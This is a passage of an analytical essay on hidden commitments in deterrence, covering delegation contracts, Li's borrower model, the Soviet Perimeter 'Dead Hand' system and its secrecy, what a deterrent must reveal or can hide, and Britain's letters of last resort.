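The responder could do better by hiring an agent to answer for her under a "tough" contract, which pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. The proposer offers $5 if he reads this contract, but if he can't read it, he may suspect that she has signed a "weak" one, which pays the agent for accepting any offer.

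Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that hidden contracts do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game. His argument assumes everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing an agent, and that the agent and employer have the same preferences over income and effort. The result is limited because Nash equilibrium allows outcomes that depend on bluffs. Even without an agent, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the proposer offers $5 because he thinks the responder would refuse $1, although she would actually accept it.

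Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, explain that hidden contracts don't add new Nash outcomes but can make the threat behind an existing one credible, because an agent with a tough contract really would refuse a low offer. Hidden contracts can do no more than this, because the proposer must still expect the contract to be tough.

Koçkesen and Ok argue that he will expect a tough contract if he can see that she has hired an agent, even though the contract is hidden. A low offer gets him $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while a high offer gets him $1 for certain. So he makes the high offer if he thinks the contract is at least 80% likely to be tough. He has good reason to think so, because she would gain nothing by paying an agent to accept a dollar she could have accepted herself.

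In another equilibrium, she hires nobody because the proposer would treat an agent's arrival as a mistake and offer $1 anyway. Koçkesen and Ok find this implausible, since people do not usually hire agents by accident. If the agent's total cost is less than the $4 she stands to gain, they expect her to hire one. A proposer who sees that expense infers that she had a reason to pay it. The cost of the secret device has the opposite effect, because an attacker who cannot see the expense infers that the defender avoided it.

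An outsider may also expect a hidden commitment because its maker has other reasons to make it. Katz points out that firms write contract terms to motivate their agents or share risk with them, and these terms may commit the agent as a side effect. Brighi and D'Amato, in *Private Information and the Commitment Value of Unobservable Investment*, consider a firm that secretly invests in cheaper production. The investment has no commitment value if the firm's prices reveal its costs, but it can help keep competitors out if they don't. Fershtman and Kalai (1997) argue in *Unobserved Delegation* that the benefits of a hidden agent depend on whether the agent works under incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

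Unlike a machine, a hidden contract can be renegotiated. A tough contract is meant to make the agent reject an offer of $1. But if the proposer makes that offer anyway, the agent and his employer would both gain by tearing up the contract and splitting the dollar. A proposer who foresees this has no reason to fear the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that free renegotiation destroys the contract's strategic effect when its terms can depend on everything that happens. The effect may survive if the employer cannot see what the proposer did, because the agent then can't prove to her that a new contract would help.

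After a nuclear attack, a president and his generals could agree to drop their plans for retaliation, whereas nobody could call off Kahn's doomsday machine. This makes the threat more credible, but only if the target expects retaliation to come from a machine rather than from people who could change their minds.

### When the strength of a commitment is private

Sometimes the other party can see a commitment but not how strong it is. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies promises of this kind, mainly through the example of a borrower who offers an investor a rate of interest. Once the investor has handed over the money, the borrower can repay it with interest or default, in which case a court seizes her assets and gives them to him. The more she owns, the more she would lose by defaulting and the more believable her promise is, but only she knows how much she owns.

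A rich borrower would do much better than a poor one if the investor could see her assets. In the units of Li's model, a borrower with assets of 0.75 or more can credibly offer 50% interest, and she gains 0.25 from the loan. A borrower with assets of 0.1 cannot credibly offer more than about 9%, and she gains about 0.083. When assets are private, both gain about 0.083, even if the investor thinks the borrower is probably rich.

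Suppose first that both borrowers offer 50%, and the investor thinks there is an 80% chance he has met a rich one. He is cautious and invests 0.2. The rich borrower repays and gains 0.1, while the poor one defaults and gains 0.3.

The rich borrower could then offer slightly under 20%. If this convinced the investor that she would repay, he would invest almost as much as before, and she would gain about 0.16. The poor borrower wouldn't make this offer, because she never pays the interest and would only get a slightly smaller loan. The investor should therefore infer that the offer comes from a borrower who means to repay, and the 50% arrangement breaks down.

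But once the old arrangement has gone, the poor borrower would rather copy the rich borrower's 20% offer and default than borrow on her own meagre terms. Any offer that raises more money than the poor borrower could get honestly will attract her, and any arrangement that the two share while only one repays will collapse as before. The only contract left is the one that a borrower known to be poor would offer. Li proves this for any number of types using the Intuitive Criterion, a standard rule under which the investor does not attribute a surprising offer to a borrower who could only lose by making it.

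Disclosure therefore helps only if it rules out the worst case. A credit rating, for example, gives each borrower the terms that the weakest borrower in her band would get. Evidence that made the investor more optimistic on average, without ruling out the weakest borrower, would not improve anyone's terms.

In many cases, a country with a secret doomsday machine is treated like a country with none, but not for Li's reason. Li's borrower is tempted to break her word after the investor has done what she wanted, so every successful loan tests her promise. A threat is tested only if the target defies it. If the target gives way, the country has the same experience whether or not its device works, and it never has to carry out the threat.

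In the attack example, the attacker stays at home if it thinks retaliation is more than about 9% likely. If it believes that one in five countries like its neighbour has a working device, and it can't tell which, it leaves all of them alone, so the armed countries protect the unarmed ones too. If it believes the figure is one in twenty, it invades. An armed country would then like to prove that it is armed, but an unarmed one can make the same announcement, so it needs evidence that an unarmed country could not produce.

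Li's argument fits another part of deterrence better. As Myerson stressed, a deterrer must also convince its target that it will not punish those who comply. The deterrer is tempted to break this promise after the target has complied, just as a borrower is tempted to default after receiving the loan. So if a government's restraint is real but impossible to verify, its adversaries may treat it like the least restrained government it could be. Li's theorem does not establish this, because it assumes that the promiser can trade slightly less cooperation for better terms, and a promise not to attack may have no terms to adjust.

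### What the target has to believe

Deterrence requires the target to believe that a commitment exists, but the target can form that belief without an announcement. It might infer the commitment from the other side's incentives or its use of an expensive agent, or assume the worst about a neighbour it cannot inspect. Some states deter others partly because people believe they hold weapons they have never declared.

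If the target would believe in a commitment device whether or not it existed, there is no deterrent reason to build it. A costly device is worth building for deterrence only if building it makes the target more likely to believe in it, which requires some evidence of the device to reach the target.

The evidence can be quite thin. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's example, a good chance that the rival would look was enough, and the leader never had to say anything. A government might likewise build a device quietly and count on foreign spies to find it. This is risky if the spies are incompetent, and even good ones may find the device without learning what sets it off. Announcing the device and offering some proof is usually simpler.

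So the first step of the argument for an asymmetry holds up well, since a deterrent commitment works only through its target's beliefs. The second step, that the maker has reason to reveal the commitment, is too strong. The maker has reason to ensure that the target finds out about it, but can sometimes rely on the target to do so unaided.

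## The Soviet Perimeter system and why it was kept secret

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a system that could order nuclear retaliation after the country's leaders were dead, and did not tell the United States. The premier in *Dr. Strangelove* made a mistake by keeping his doomsday machine secret. Whether the Soviet Union made the same mistake depends on what Perimeter was for, and the people who worked on it disagree about that.

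### From the Kremlin to the silos

Soviet leaders feared *decapitation*, a strike that would kill them before they could order a reply. David Hoffman, a former Moscow bureau chief of the *Washington Post* and author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the late Cold War, explained this fear in an interview with Daily Kos (2009). In 1980 President Carter signed PD-59, a top-secret directive that made the Soviet leadership a target, and American officials leaked that part so that Moscow would hear of it. NATO then stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin thought could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. But the idea of a system that could outlive the leadership was older, and Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, dates it to the 1970s in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993).

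The Soviets called the system Perimeter, and some called it the Dead Hand. Its operation began with a *preliminary command*, which only the supreme commander could give. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in the analyst Pavel Podvig's book on Russian nuclear weapons, explains that this command connected the parts of the command network so that a launch order could pass through them, but did not itself launch anything. The supreme commander would normally give it after satellites or radars had reported incoming missiles, but he could also give it earlier in a crisis. When he gave it, he would probably also authorise the command centres to retaliate without him.

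In Blair's account, the General Staff did this by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes that normally prevented lower ranks from firing missiles on their own. Once the station had this part, it could operate without the General Staff.

The system then monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it found any, according to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), it would check whether any line to the General Staff's war room still worked. If one did, and perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack, the system would shut down, since officials who could order retaliation were presumably still alive. If every line was dead, authority to launch would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

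Hoffman describes the bunker as a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow, with three or four officers inside. They had the power to retaliate if all three conditions on a checklist were met: the system was switched on, they had lost all contact with the Kremlin and the commanders, and there was evidence of nuclear strikes.

They would do so by launching *command missiles*, which carried radio transmitters. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, these would fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, continuously broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Any silo missile that survived the attack and received the signal could launch without its crew doing anything. Relay stations could probably pass the order on to submarines and bombers.

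### How automatic it was

Blair wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if an attack killed the top commanders. A small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and the rest was fully automated. In Thompson's account, the team had a more important role. His main source was Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had served for thirty years in the Strategic Rocket Forces and the General Staff and had helped build Perimeter. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker can launch but don't have to. He said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human. When Thompson asked what he would do if he were in the bunker, Yarynich said he didn't know.

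Podvig disagreed with both of them in a 2006 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. He wrote that the Soviet Union had never built an automatic doomsday machine and that Perimeter was just a way of sending launch orders when other lines were down. He told a reader that it "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Podvig (2026) was less categorical in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, where he wrote that the command system as a whole could in principle work automatically once somebody had given the preliminary command. He added that this was already possible in the 1980s, although the Soviets did not use it that way.

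Part of this disagreement is about what "Perimeter" refers to. Podvig uses the name for the command missiles and the equipment that controls them, which only relay an order given elsewhere. Blair and Thompson use it for the whole arrangement, including the sensors and the bunker. All three think a human had to activate the system beforehand and that the order could bypass missile crews in the field. They differ over whether the officers in the bunker had a real decision to make.

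Former Soviet officials contradict one another on the same question. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records their recollections. In a December 1992 interview in the second volume, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that a system was in place that would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone. He said that nobody would have to push a button, but that the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

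Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told the same interviewer that it "was never realized". His institute's director and the Central Committee secretary for military industry had both approved the design, but Marshal Akhromeev, the Chief of the General Staff, rejected it. According to Surikov, Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, who had described the trigger as if it existed. Either Surikov was wrong about this or Korobushin mistook a plan for a working system. Both interviews survive only as summaries written from notes, so Korobushin may also have been more careful than he appears.

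The other witnesses don't settle the matter. General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had looked into automatic systems and stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. *Dead Hand Revealed* (2010) summarises an interview in which Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee adviser, said that the command missiles could be launched by an order from the centre or, once the leaders had lifted a block, by sensors. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) leaves open whether the automatic trigger ever became fully operational.

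The chapter in Podvig's book describes an automatic design for Perimeter that the planners rejected. The supreme commander would have activated the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command missiles would have launched unless he sent an order to stop within a set time. This would have guaranteed retaliation if he died and let him cancel it if the alarm was false, but the planners worried that nobody would be able to stop the countdown.

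Podvig now doubts that it matters much whether a human performs the last step. An officer deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on does only what a circuit could do. But officers do not always follow the procedure. Yarynich described an incident in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error and did not. Such independent judgment makes a crew safer, but it also makes the threat a little less certain, because an attacker can hope that the officers will refuse.

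### Belyakov's proposal

The best written evidence on the automatic mode is an internal Central Committee document from 1985, which Podvig published with his 2006 post. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the head of the Committee's military industry department, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to an extremely important proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command would activate in a crisis. He added in parentheses, "with a notification to the adversary".

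The automatic system was probably not in service in 1985, since Belyakov would hardly have complained about the neglect of a proposal that engineers had already carried out. This fits Surikov's account better than Korobushin's. It also fits Surikov's description of the two sides, in which the officials responsible for military industry favoured automation and the General Staff opposed it. Burr and Savranskaya report that the defence industry often pushed the armed forces to take weapons they hadn't asked for.

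The words in parentheses show that a senior official in Moscow understood the problem Dr. Strangelove pointed out. Belyakov connected the automatic mode with an announcement, as Kahn had done with his machine, but the Soviets deployed a system without an automatic mode and did not announce it.

Podvig presumes that the leaders would have given the preliminary command at the start of the crisis and informed the adversary then. The Americans would have had little time to look for weaknesses, but also little time to check whether the claim was true. A president who first heard of a doomsday machine during a confrontation might well have thought it was a bluff. He might also have thought that the Soviets were preparing to strike. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, any move to high alert carries this risk.

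### What the Americans saw

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched forty minutes apart and saw nothing unusual about them. Blair later worked out what had happened by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

The General Staff had started the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending the "fail deadly" message to the radio station near Moscow. The station then sent a launch order to a modified SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. This missile flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space to an SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile. The SS-18 launched from its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The Americans had watched a complete rehearsal of the Dead Hand without knowing what it was. Smith (2009) writes in *The Dead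 Hand* that analysts understood its significance only as the Cold War was ending.

Blair published his findings in the *New York Times* on 8 October 1993. Korobushin had described the system to the Pentagon's contractor ten months earlier, but his interview was not made public until 2009. In 1994, Yarynich published work in Russian on nuclear command and control.

This publicity had surprisingly little effect. George Shultz, secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson for his 2009 article that he had never heard of Perimeter. James Woolsey, who had been running the CIA when Blair's article appeared, said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Yuli Kvitsinsky, the chief Soviet arms negotiator when Perimeter was created, said that nobody had told him about it either.

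These conversations took place 25 years after the events, and the people involved may have forgotten some details. Some intelligence analysts may also have known more than Shultz did. But a deterrent has to influence the people who would decide on an attack or advise the president about one, and Shultz, as secretary of state, was one of them.

From 1961 to 1990, the United States ran an operation called Looking Glass, which kept an aircraft in the air at all times with a crew that could order a missile launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. The Americans also had command missiles and sensors that could detect nuclear explosions, but they never combined these into a single retaliatory system like Perimeter because they feared an accident. They relied more on people who had authority to act. According to Thompson, they told the Soviets all about Looking Glass to deter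 them.

Korobushin confirmed in his interview that the Soviets knew about American flying command posts, although he did not say how they found out. He knew that the aircraft used a recording of the president's voice to activate launch commands. But when the interviewer asked why the Soviets had feared an imminent attack in the early 1980s, he listed the flying command posts among the American actions that suggested one was coming. The Americans had shown that they could retaliate, but it was harder for them to show what Myerson calls restraint. Korobushin added that in 1977 the Soviets had developed "a similar but better system".

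### Habit and fear

One explanation for the silence is that the Soviet military kept nearly everything secret. Akhromeev told Hines and colleagues that the General Staff probably would not have briefed even a KGB officer on its secrets, especially one on his way to an embassy in the West. He was talking about the war scare of the early 1980s, not about Perimeter, but people with this attitude would probably have kept a new command system secret too. The habit lasted at least until 2009, when Thompson raised the subject with a former Rocket Forces official in Moscow and was soon shown out of the room.

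Habit can explain why no officer volunteered the information, but the Soviet government could publicise a nuclear commitment when it wanted to. In 1982 it announced that it would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. It could have announced Perimeter in the same way, and Belyakov's memo suggests that the idea of informing the Americans reached the Central Committee. But Belyakov complained about a lack of attention rather than a refusal, so perhaps nobody ever decided to stay silent.

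The officers who built the system may not have thought of it as a message to anyone. When the interviewer asked Korobushin whether the Soviets had used the term "deterrence", he said that the leaders might have had such a concept, but that military planners calculated what they needed to launch missiles during an attack. If the leaders thought the arsenal itself was enough to frighten the Americans, they may have seen Perimeter as a technical fix for a weak point in the command network.

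The Soviets may also have been afraid that the Americans would find a way to defeat the system. Hoffman suggests this explanation but admits he has no proof. Thompson reports the same fear as a partial explanation, and said in a radio interview published by KPBS (2009) that the United States might have tried to disable, trick or destroy the system. This fear was reasonable. According to Blair, the launch order passed through a radio station and a buried antenna near Moscow before it reached the command missiles. If the Americans had found these sites, they could have targeted them in a first strike. If they had understood the sensors and signals, they could have looked for ways to deceive or jam them.

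However, the fear of countermeasures is a much better reason for hiding the radio station than for hiding the system's existence. Announcing only that the system existed would have given the Americans little more than a reason to start looking, and any deterrer has to accept that risk. The fear explains the silence only if the Soviets expected to gain little by telling the Americans.

### A system to restrain Moscow

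Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, told Thompson that Perimeter was meant to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. Zheleznyakov said it was meant "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", who could be confident of revenge whatever happened. For that purpose, the Soviets might not have needed to tell the Americans anything.

Soviet planners assumed that after the Pershing deployment they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A malfunction or a flock of geese could trigger the warning. A leader who thought he would lose his only chance to retaliate if he waited might launch on a doubtful signal. With Perimeter, he could activate the system and wait. If the warning was false, the system would stand down, and if the attack was real, the officers in the bunker could retaliate after his death.

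A small calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a leader thinks that letting an attack go unanswered would be exactly as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. Let *q* be the probability he assigns to the warning being real, and let *s* be the probability he assigns to retaliation still happening if he waits. Waiting goes wrong if the attack is real and retaliation fails, while launching goes wrong if the warning is false. So he prefers to wait as long as

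*q*(1 − *s*) < 1 − *q*.

If he thinks there is only a 10% chance of retaliation after his death, he launches once he is more than about 53% sure the attack is real. If Perimeter raises this chance to 90%, he waits until he is about 91% sure. The calculation leaves out any military advantage of striking first, which would make him more willing to launch.

The probability *s* is the leader's own estimate, so Perimeter can calm him only if he knows about it and trusts it. On this account, the Soviets wanted to change the behaviour of people in Moscow who already knew about the system, so it didn't matter whether Shultz had heard of it. The supreme commander had to activate Perimeter himself, and Surikov's testimony shows that the Chief of the General Staff and a Central Committee secretary had argued over its design.

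Thompson says that the Soviets built a system "to deter themselves", but this is a loose use of "deter", because Perimeter reassured the Soviet leaders that they would lose nothing by waiting, rather than threatening them. Like a deterrent, though, it worked by affecting what they believed.

The theory is attractive, but Thompson names only two people who vouch for it, Yarynich and Zheleznyakov. A third Russian source, the defence adviser Vitali Tsygichko, confirmed that the system existed, but Thompson does not report any comment from him on its purpose. The automatic design that the planners rejected gives the theory some support, since it would have let leaders respond to an early warning and cancel if the warning was false. But the chapter that describes this design draws partly on Yarynich's writings, so it is not fully independent evidence.

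Other testimony casts doubt on whether Perimeter had much calming effect. Surikov said the Soviet Union's basic position was to strike first if it thought an attack was coming, because well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could absorb an attack and still respond effectively. Korobushin was proud of a control system that could send a decision from Moscow to every launch site in 13 seconds, so that Soviet missiles could leave before American warheads landed. Perimeter was supposed to make such hurried launches unnecessary. Podvig, by contrast, believes that Soviet forces had planned since the early 1970s mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack.

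Even if Yarynich was right about Perimeter's purpose, that purpose does not fully explain the secrecy. A system that restrained Moscow could also have deterred Washington, and Yarynich himself thought the Soviets should have disclosed it. But if they mainly wanted to restrain their own leaders, they could keep the system secret without defeating that purpose. Ordinary military habit and a moderate fear of countermeasures would have been enough to keep them quiet. This combination seems more plausible than any single explanation, but the record is too thin to prove it.

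Hoffman thinks the secrecy was dangerous whatever the reason for it. An American planner in the mid-1980s might have concluded that a strike on Moscow would paralyse the Soviet arsenal. Perimeter would have made that conclusion wrong, but because the system was secret, the planner could still have relied on it in a crisis.

### The bunker in the Urals

Russian officials have since been more willing to mention the system. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, mentioned Perimeter in an online quarrel with President Trump, telling him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, even as he called it nonexistent. Trump announced the next day in response that he had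 ordered two nuclear submarines into position.

In September 2026, journalists published the most detailed evidence so far about Object 1335, one of the places from which a launch order could come. It is a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) is part of a joint investigation with the *Sunday Times* and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian group. Danwatch, a Danish media organisation, had collected more than two million Russian military procurement documents from a public database. The Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access, but the journalists got around the restrictions with scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

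Western intelligence services had known about the mountain since the Cold War, but the documents revealed the extent of the work inside it. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. In 2020 alone, contractors installed 5,429 light fixtures. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026), the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

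Some of the evidence came from Russian officers who had written openly about the site. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had taken part in the upgrade, wrote that work was under way there to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. A colonel named Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. Khalin wrote in 2026 that it was technically capable of carrying out an automatic retaliatory strike. The Russian history magazine *Rodina* (2026) reported the investigation's findings two days after Danwatch published them.

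Podvig accepts that there was a large upgrade but rejects the word "reactivated". "Nothing was ever deactivated," he told The Insider. He points to a poster that the Dossier Center found about the history of the military unit that runs the bunker. Soviet engineers first proposed a command post of this kind between 1975 and 1980, chose the mountain partly because radio waves pass unusually well through its rock, and began construction in 1982. The work has continued under Russian presidential decrees. Podvig sees nothing in it to suggest that Russia has changed how it controls its nuclear forces, and he considers it normal for a nuclear power to want a command system that can survive an attack.

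He is also unimpressed by Khalin's statement that the bunker can work automatically, because he thinks the Soviet system already could in the 1980s. He is more worried about automation at an earlier stage, when computers assess a warning and officers have a few minutes to decide whether it is real.

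## Which parts of a deterrent must be known and which can stay secret

The Soviets had a better reason to hide Perimeter's radio station than to hide the system itself. Other deterrents can also be divided into parts that must be known and parts that can stay secret. For each part, the deterrer has to ask whether the target must know about it to be deterred, and whether knowing about it would help the target defeat the commitment.

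### Five things to reveal or hide

A shopkeeper with a burglar alarm usually puts a notice about it in the window. Burglars who read it can guess that breaking in sets off the alarm and that the police will then come. The shopkeeper does not tell them how the alarm is wired or where the control box is. A military deterrent has the same five parts: its existence, what triggers it, the response that follows, how it works and where it is.

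| Part | Does the target need to know it? | Would knowing it help the target defeat the commitment? |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment exists | Yes, or at least suspect it | A little, by giving it a reason to investigate |
| What triggers it | Roughly | Somewhat, because it can stop just short of the line |
| What it will do | Only that the damage would be bad enough | Somewhat, because it can prepare defences |
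| How it works | No, but it needs some reason to think that it works | Often a great deal |
| Where it is | No | A great deal, if it can reach the place |

The trigger, meaning the act that brings on the punishment, is the hardest part to classify. By Myerson's argument, the attacker needs some idea of what it is, yet Britain keeps it vague. According to the UK government's August 2026 guide, *The UK’s nuclear deterrent*, Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and it deliberately leaves unclear exactly when, how and on what scale. According to the UK Defence Journal's *UK keeps nuclear weapons first use ambiguity*, governments do this to stop enemies from assuming that some forms of attack are safely below the nuclear threshold.

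In the attack example, the attacker stays at home if it thinks retaliation is more than about 9% likely. Suppose Britain would really use nuclear weapons only in reply to nuclear weapons. If it announced this, an enemy planning a nerve gas attack would put the chance of nuclear retaliation at zero and go ahead. If Britain leaves the matter open and the enemy puts the chance at 10%, the enemy holds back, even though Britain would not have answered nerve gas with nuclear weapons.

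Vagueness works here only because it has limits. The enemy can be confident that Britain will not use nuclear weapons against a country that leaves it and its allies alone, and that a nuclear attack on London would very probably bring a nuclear reply. It doesn't need to know exactly where the line falls between these two cases. A machine that retaliated automatically would need a clearer line, because nobody could decide to overlook an accidental crossing.

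A deterrent can also work when the target is quite uncertain about the size of the response. In the attack example, a 2% chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attacker who would lose 500, and a 1% chance is enough if the loss is 1,000. An attacker who thinks retaliation is 20% likely is therefore deterred whether the loss would be 500 or 1,000.

Britain used to publish some of these details. Gower's *United Kingdom* (2019) reported that each missile submarine on patrol carried eight missiles and no more than 40 warheads. The UK government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021) described British resolve and capability as "beyond doubt" but extended the ambiguity, and the government stopped publishing the numbers.

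The clearest example of something that can stay secret is a missile submarine's location. Hiding it keeps an enemy from sinking the submarine and doesn't make the enemy any less afraid of it. John Gower, a retired rear admiral who commanded two submarines and later oversaw nuclear policy at the Ministry of Defence, considers being undetectable the missile submarine's greatest strength. A submarine on patrol receives messages but sends none unless it can no longer do its job, so engineers had to design a command system that never needs a reply.

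### Weapons that fail once the enemy understands them

The hardest choices are about whether to reveal how a weapon works. A new tank can still fight after the enemy learns how it works, but a *clandestine capability* loses much of its effect, because it depends on a weakness that the enemy could then repair. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) gives the example of reported American efforts to use cyber and electronic attacks to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If the North Koreans found out which flaws the Americans were exploiting, they could fix them.

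The machine in *Dr. Strangelove* would have worked just as well after an announcement, so it was not clandestine in this sense. A government with a clandestine capability is in a worse position than the Soviet premier. If it says nothing, it deters nobody. If it claims it can switch off the enemy's missiles, the enemy may not believe it, just as an American general in the film dismisses the doomsday machine as a trick. If it proves this with a demonstration, the enemy can study what happened and repair the flaw.

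A deterrer cannot always reveal one part of a deterrent and hide another, which is a problem for the list of five parts. A missile test proves that the missile flies but doesn't disclose how engineers built its guidance system. Demonstrating a software flaw, however, may lead the enemy straight to it, in which case the only convincing evidence that the capability exists also exposes how it works.

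Brendan Green and Austin Long think governments should sometimes accept the risk of revealing a military capability. *Conceal or Reveal* (2020) argues that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace it and if the adversary would have trouble developing a countermeasure. Long explained the reasoning in a 2021 International Security podcast interview, *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*. Losing one capability of many does little harm, and if the enemy needs years to respond, the capability stays useful in the meantime. A capability that is both irreplaceable and easy to counter will be among a state's deepest secrets. Cases where only one condition holds are harder to predict.

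Their best evidence is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines very well, and it valued this partly because it had few other ways of getting such early warning of a major war. It expected that the Soviets could easily counter the tracking if they learned of it, so it kept the capability secret. Then a spy ring led by John Walker, who worked in the US Navy, told the Soviets. They built missiles with a much longer range and moved their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of its ability to track them.

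By the 1980s, the Americans had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever they knew. Admirals began to talk much more openly about submarine tracking, including in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength that was too high to climb. This comparison is useful because the Americans' view of how the Soviets could respond changed while the rivals and the type of weapon stayed the same.

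The two extreme cases are weaker evidence about deterrence. One is CANOPY WING, an alleged American programme of the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command electronically. The Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses it targeted fairly easily, so the Americans had good reason to keep it secret. But what is known about the programme comes from East German intelligence. In the other case, from 1983, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications after the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner. The intercepts were not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their procedures. But the administration released them to expose a Soviet lie, not to deter an attack.

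Stealth aircraft show how a government might reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets learn that stealth worked but allegedly fed them false technical information. In 1988, the CIA found no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter stealth. Green and Long say only that this "may have bolstered deterrence", and the Soviets might have failed to find a countermeasure even without the deception. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successes of a wider American strategy, which aimed partly to make adversaries waste money on the wrong weapons.

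James Holmes of the US Naval War College similarly suggests in *Article Review 145* (2020) that a navy might show it can hit ships from a certain distance without releasing technical data about the missile. He also warns that a weapon kept completely secret may perform badly because nobody has practised with it under realistic conditions. What observers can see may also mislead them. Soviet warships looked more formidable than American ones because they carried their missiles and guns on deck, while the American ships kept better missiles out of sight inside the hull.

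The timing of a disclosure also matters. Long doubts that revealing a clandestine capability during a crisis usually achieves much, because the adversary may back down, spend two years fixing the weaknesses it has just learned about, and then return to the same dispute. He sees more value in revealing capabilities during a long peacetime rivalry, when the disclosure can influence what the adversary builds. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen is more favourable to disclosure in a crisis, and says it can replace direct military action, lower the risks of brinkmanship and make up for weakness on the battlefield.

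In *Correspondence* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog raise a danger that neither of the two conditions covers, the spread of military technology. They raise it against Green and Long, who reply in the same exchange. A capability might be replaceable for its owner and hard for its main rival to counter, yet easy for a third country to copy. The two conditions would then favour revealing it, even though the owner might come to regret this. Green and Long could answer that copying a weapon often takes the same technical knowledge as defeating it, so a government that shows only the weapon's effects limits both dangers. This answer is weaker where the main obstacle to copying was that nobody else knew such a weapon was possible.

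### The prime minister's letters

Britain's letters of last resort, which submarine captains would open after a devastating nuclear attack, are a test case for whether a government can hide the response itself. Gordon Brown wrote four by hand soon after becoming prime minister in 2007, one for each missile submarine. According to Knight, in *Finger on the nuclear button*, officials destroy the old letters unread when a new prime minister takes office.

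The public knows much about the rest of the arrangement. In 2008, the government disclosed some of the procedures to the BBC for a radio programme, *The Human Button*. Gower notes that the missiles have no locks that require a code from London, which suggests that each submarine carries everything it needs to launch them. An enemy therefore knows that a surviving submarine could retaliate, but not whether the prime minister has told it to.

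Gower argues that the letters deter whatever the prime minister has written, because an enemy can't rule out an order to retaliate. This holds only if the enemy thinks such an order is likely enough. By 2008, only two people who might have had to make the decision had said publicly what they would have done. James Callaghan, a former prime minister, said he would have retaliated if he had felt it was necessary, but would never have forgiven himself if he had survived. Denis Healey, whom Harold Wilson chose in the 1960s to make the decision if Wilson was killed, said he would have refused, because most of the dead would have been innocent civilians.

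Two people are too few to generalize from, but suppose an enemy concludes that half of all prime ministers would order retaliation. In the attack example, a 50% chance is far more than enough to deter, so secret letters protect Britain under every prime minister. Public letters would protect it only under the half who had ordered retaliation. Landis and Schwartzbach are right that a secret letter does not fully commit Britain to retaliate, but a public letter would sometimes commit it not to. Secrecy would be a mistake only if enemies thought that almost no prime minister would retaliate, in which case the few who would might want to prove it.

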